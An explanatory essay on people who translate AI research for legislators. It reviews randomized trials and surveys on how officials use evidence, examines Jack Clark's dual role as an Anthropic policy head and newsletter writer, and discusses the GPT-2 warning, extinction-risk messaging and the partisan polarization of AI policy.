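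State governments seem to get much less help from technical translators than the federal government does. California, New York and Illinois have all passed transparency laws for developers of advanced AI, and Illinois has banned AI mental health services. These laws raise many of the same technical questions as federal ones, but TechCongress and Horizon place their fellows in Washington. Many smaller countries probably also have too few translators. TechCongress accepts only US citizens and some immigrants who arrived as children, so translators in other countries will often have to find policy jobs on their own.

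Some subjects also get too little attention. In August 2025 Ball said that AI agents would soon buy and sell on people's behalf, and that he saw little discussion of how to regulate this. He had wanted the Action Plan to include detailed examples of AI in hospital records and veterans' health care, but ran out of time. What labs do with their most powerful models before releasing them is also neglected. TechCongress found congressional offices eager for fellows from less traditional technical backgrounds, and now recruits for energy, government services and science funding. A translator who knows one of these fields well may be more useful than one more who follows the leading labs.

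### What is left when AI can summarise the papers

A legislator's aide can now paste a paper into an AI model and get a readable summary in seconds. In September 2025 the US House of Representatives announced that it would offer staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which it had banned from their devices in March 2024. Good figures on how many aides use it to read research are hard to find. Ball, at least, used language models at the White House to simulate meetings in which agencies would comment on his drafts. He later used Anthropic's Fable model to critique a 70-page expert rebuttal in a case of his before the federal energy regulator.

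Models that can do this can certainly summarise a paper on computer chips, so a newsletter that only restates abstracts in plainer words has little future. The models can also check a translator's work, and one might have caught Clark's reversed line about tokens in the AscendGYM item.

Todd notes that radiologists remain in demand even though AI reads images well, because they spend only about a third of their time on images. Summarising is likewise only part of a translator's job. An aide has to know that a paper exists before asking a model about it, and someone has to notice that a test of Chinese software bears on next month's vote on export controls. A model can help with that too if the aide thinks to ask, so the translator's advantage may shrink. Todd expects demand for a job to fall eventually if AI can do all of it.

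Work that depends on people will probably last longer. A translator can call researchers and ask what went wrong in the experiments they left out, or learn from a committee's staff which question is holding up a bill. Neither answer is in a published paper. Khan made the related point, about fellowship applications, that everyone has access to the same models drawing on the same sources. Ball expects readers to keep valuing words they trust a person wrote. Legislators will also want someone to call if they repeat a wrong figure in a hearing.

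## Whether it changes decisions, and how it goes wrong

Researchers have tested whether giving policymakers someone to call makes a difference. The two best trials show which kinds of explanation officials respond to, though neither was about AI or measured whether the resulting policy was good.

### Two trials on explaining research

Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to two groups in a trial published in 2021 as *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. In one group, trained staff asked each office what help it needed on child and family policy, then set up meetings with researchers who knew the subject. The offices could ask these researchers for fact sheets, briefings or comments on draft bills. Offices in the other group got publicly available research materials, roughly what a newsletter subscriber gets.

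Over the next six months, 23 percent more of the offices with meetings introduced a child or family bill that mentioned research evidence. The groups had not differed on this before the trial. In surveys, staff in the offices with meetings also rated research 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for designing or defending a policy.

The result on bills is encouraging, but the measure is weak. A bill counted if it cited a study or only called for one, and a sponsor can add such a call without changing anything else in the bill. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) points to a review of 30 years of federal behavioural health bills, in which those that cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law. However, sponsors with capable staff are probably better at both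 finding research and passing bills, so the citations may not be why those bills passed.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured an actual change in policy. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 Brazilian mayors in their study, all attending a 2016 convention, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. Earlier trials had found that such letters get more people to pay. An instructor presented the results without jargon, and the mayors left with a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

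About 32 percent of the municipalities in the uninvited group adopted the policy. Attending the session raised the chance by about 10 percentage points. Hjort and colleagues estimated this by comparing everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, then scaling up the difference because 62 percent of invited mayors stayed away. This avoids comparing keen mayors with uninterested ones. Before scaling, the difference was about 4 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of an invitation. The 10-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be from about zero to 20 points.

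In a separate experiment, the same team let 764 municipal officials spend lottery tickets to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36, and about three-quarters changed their beliefs in response to what they learned. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but not by enough. Under some simplifying assumptions, the weight a person gives a study, relative to their prior beliefs, should grow in proportion to its sample size. Yet officials gave one study only 1.8 times the relative weight of another that was 10.9 times smaller. A translator should therefore report a study's sample size and explain what it means for the result.

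Not all of this carries over to AI. A Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters without asking a legislature, the letters are cheap, and several trials had measured their effect. Few AI rules have comparable evidence behind them, and a member of Congress who becomes convinced of one can't enact it alone. Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that recommending the letters without presenting the research would have worked as well.

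The practical lessons carry over better. Officials made time for research when someone brought them a short version that was relevant to something they could do. In Brazil, tax officials who had not attended the convention also ended up with more accurate beliefs, perhaps because the mayors had a brief to pass on. The congressional trial suggests that personal contact adds something to written material, but neither trial tested a newsletter.

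### What legislators do with information about AI

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a large experiment about AI, in which the researchers and a nonpartisan think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave facts and a fact sheet, and a comparison group read only about the think tank. According to the resulting paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the facts raised engagement by 28 percent and the stories by 34 percent.

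Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured attention, not decisions. It is still a useful warning to translators who think accuracy will get their work read. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, so emails are least likely to reach the legislators who most need help.

More recent evidence comes mainly from surveys. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Thirty percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 percent did not. This suggests a need for translators, but demand may be weak because 57 percent also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, and people seldom read up on a decision they don't expect to make.

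Using AI does not seem to settle officials' views of it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports on a March 2026 poll that 40 Ohio legislators answered. Most used AI in their work, yet 38 percent were undecided about whether the government should use it more.

### The translator has a stake

Legislators also care who does the explaining. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions, but the same expertise did change them when a legislative staffer provided it. Clark, as an AI company's head of policy, is much closer to a lobbyist than to a staffer.

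Clark has been open about this problem. He introduced issue 477, in October 2026, by describing himself as a narrator of what is happening in AI, a principal agent behind it, and a translator between communities. He said he was trying to be truthful and to be clear about his own culpability. The issue contained a lecture he had just given at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, where he told economists, bankers and policymakers that "the singularity is here", meaning that AI has begun to speed up science so much that people will struggle to keep up. Listeners who believed him would conclude that companies like Anthropic are enormously important, a belief that benefits Anthropic whether or not it is true.

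The best-known attack on Clark's motives came a year earlier. On 13 October 2025, Clark published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they really are creatures. He said he was "deeply afraid" and that the public should force AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

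The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to regulate in its favour, for instance through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

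Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Market Briefs quoted a statement from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about being honest about risks and benefits. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that treating safety talk as a commercial tactic was convenient for people who want faster AI development. None of these responses addresses whether the rules would help Anthropic.

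A better defence is that Clark wrote in 2024 that he was increasingly at odds with proposals to require a licence to develop AI. Licences keep newcomers out, so a company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably like them. In 2025 he asked for disclosure, which would apply to Anthropic too, though the paperwork could burden a small company more.

Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported in August that Sacks, who had left his White House post, was still repeating the charge. A DMV is a state office that licenses American drivers. If the description is fair, Anthropic's chief executive now wants something close to what Clark argued against. Sacks has his own interests as a technology investor, and outsiders are unlikely to establish anyone's motives.

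In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offered a test that does not depend on motives. His "honest broker" resembles a translator who sets out the options, while his "issue advocate" presses for one of them. Pielke considers both roles legitimate but objects to advocacy presented as plain science.

By this test Clark's 2025 speech was open advocacy, since he said what he wanted and did not discuss the alternatives. His summaries of papers are harder to classify, because readers take them as reporting. A good sign in any translator's work is a fair description of a policy that the translator's employer would dislike. If a year of issues contains none, readers should look elsewhere for policy options.

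The best argument for listening to Clark anyway is that insiders see things outsiders cannot. In the 2025 speech he remembered walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the days of its first language models, feeling that they were "seeing around a corner". They had watched systems improve as OpenAI used more computing power, expected this to continue, and were right. More recently, in the Bangkok lecture, he said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. A finance ministry forecasting productivity would want that figure and could get it only from Anthropic.

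But the ministry could not check the figure, and ten times as much code does not mean ten times as much progress. Inside information becomes much more useful when companies have to publish it in a form others can examine. The disclosure Clark calls for would help, because translators with no stake in a company could then explain its data.

Legislators seem to want such people. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a health policy study, every legislator interviewed thought that independent research agencies were the best way to get more evidence into their work. One wished that bill ideas "were driven by evidence instead of lobbyists".

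### The warning comes too early

Insiders can also be wrong about timing. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full model, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Language models later became good enough to do these things cheaply, but by then many people remembered the GPT-2 warning as hype.

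Clark looked back on the episode in 2024 and concluded that in policy "a little goes a long way". He now thinks it is better to argue for a few ideas that would be good in any future than to bet on one forecast. In his view, governments rarely give up power, so whatever they get today is the least they will have later. He had come to doubt proposals for licences, a worldwide pause, new bureaucracies, and rules that make large open-source models harder to release. He also warned that people who push unpopular measures create an organised opposition.

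Clark still agreed with one proposal from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. This monitoring would be useful whether progress turned out fast or slow.

AI policy is easier to reverse than Clark suggests. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted about 15 months before President Trump revoked it. Modest proposals may also be inadequate, because if the alarming forecast proves correct, a government that only monitored the danger will have documented the harm without preventing it.

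In his 2025 speech, Clark said he expected a crisis that would give policymakers political cover for more ambitious measures, and he wanted policy ideas and a system of disclosure to be ready before it came. Opinion can change quickly. Hatz and colleagues found that the share of local officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but the study can't show that it caused the change.

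An early warning may therefore be worth giving even if it persuades few people, as long as it comes with something officials can prepare. It also lasts longer if the translator ties it to a condition instead of a date. A warning such as "If a model can do this task without help, this rule will stop working" remains useful when progress is slower than expected, unlike "This will happen by next year."

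### The message is too strange to act on

Some warnings would sound strange at any time. In a 2025 essay on "eschatological" AI policy, the work of people who fear AI could end the world, Clark imagined a senior policymaker's day. Over breakfast she thinks about a land war in Europe and the risk of inflation. On the way to work she worries about conflict between the US and China, and then she reads a classified briefing on groups planning attacks. After that, an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everyone will die unless she makes it her priority.

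Suppose she believes this and acts. Clark pointed out that if she succeeds, she will have prevented something that most people never expected, so nobody can tell whether she did the right thing. When she asks the AI expert how she did, the expert says she has gained some time for the really hard problems. Clark did not blame either of them, but he thought people with these fears often fail to realise how crazy they sound.

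A translator can tell this is happening when a meeting ends politely but the official has no idea what to do next. Clark seems to have followed some of his own advice in Bangkok. He acknowledged that his listeners were already dealing with many other threats, gave examples from mathematics, biology and robotics, and concentrated on how countries could share in the benefits. But he also told an audience of central bankers that the singularity had begun, and some of them probably remembered that word but forgot the examples.

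Plainer language can mislead officials, as when a translator who believes that AI could kill everyone describes it as a risk to productivity. Strange messages sometimes win support, too. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* describes how British lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign about extinction from superintelligence. But signing a statement is much easier than writing a law, so a translator who wants more than a signature has to give officials a next step within their powers. The state legislators in Schiff and Schiff's experiment responded well to the story of one man's wrongful arrest. A translator could start from a harm that has already happened and then explain how more capable systems might make it worse.

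### Information is not what is missing

In a thread of blunt opinions, Clark wrote that most immediate problems in AI policy are about who holds power. This is an awkward view for someone who writes an explanatory newsletter, because it implies that a policymaker can understand a paper and still do nothing if the people who would lose from a new rule are more powerful than those who would gain.

Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but disagreed much more about what to do, so more explanation of the effects would not have closed that gap. Politicians can also use research to defend positions they already hold. The Journalist's Resource described a study of policy documents from 1995 to 2021, which found very little overlap between the research that Democratic and Republican congressional committees cited.

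The Ohio poll shows a disagreement over which level of government should have authority over AI, which no paper on machine learning could settle. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7 percent wanted the states to. Among Republicans, 28 percent preferred federal regulation and 40 percent preferred state regulation. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so a few people could change them a lot. A translator can explain what each level of government is able to inspect or enforce, but has to leave the choice to the legislators.

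In Brazil, however, a lack of information did seem to be holding back policy. Reminder letters brought in money and offended few people, so mayors who learned how well they worked had little reason not to use them. Some AI decisions are like this, such as which tests an agency should run before it buys a system. Information will probably have less effect in a fight over who may build the most powerful models, where large companies have a lot to lose.

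Timing also matters. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed 129 state legislators. Only about 2 percent of those they contacted replied, so the case studies are the stronger evidence. In these early debates the parties often compromised, partly because neither had a settled position and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Later, lobbying became better organised, the parties linked AI to issues they already fought over, and legislators moved from loose measures to stricter rules that were harder to agree on.

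This makes the GPT-2 lesson harder to apply. A translator may lose credibility by speaking up before the evidence is firm, but waiting for certainty may give the parties time to take sides.
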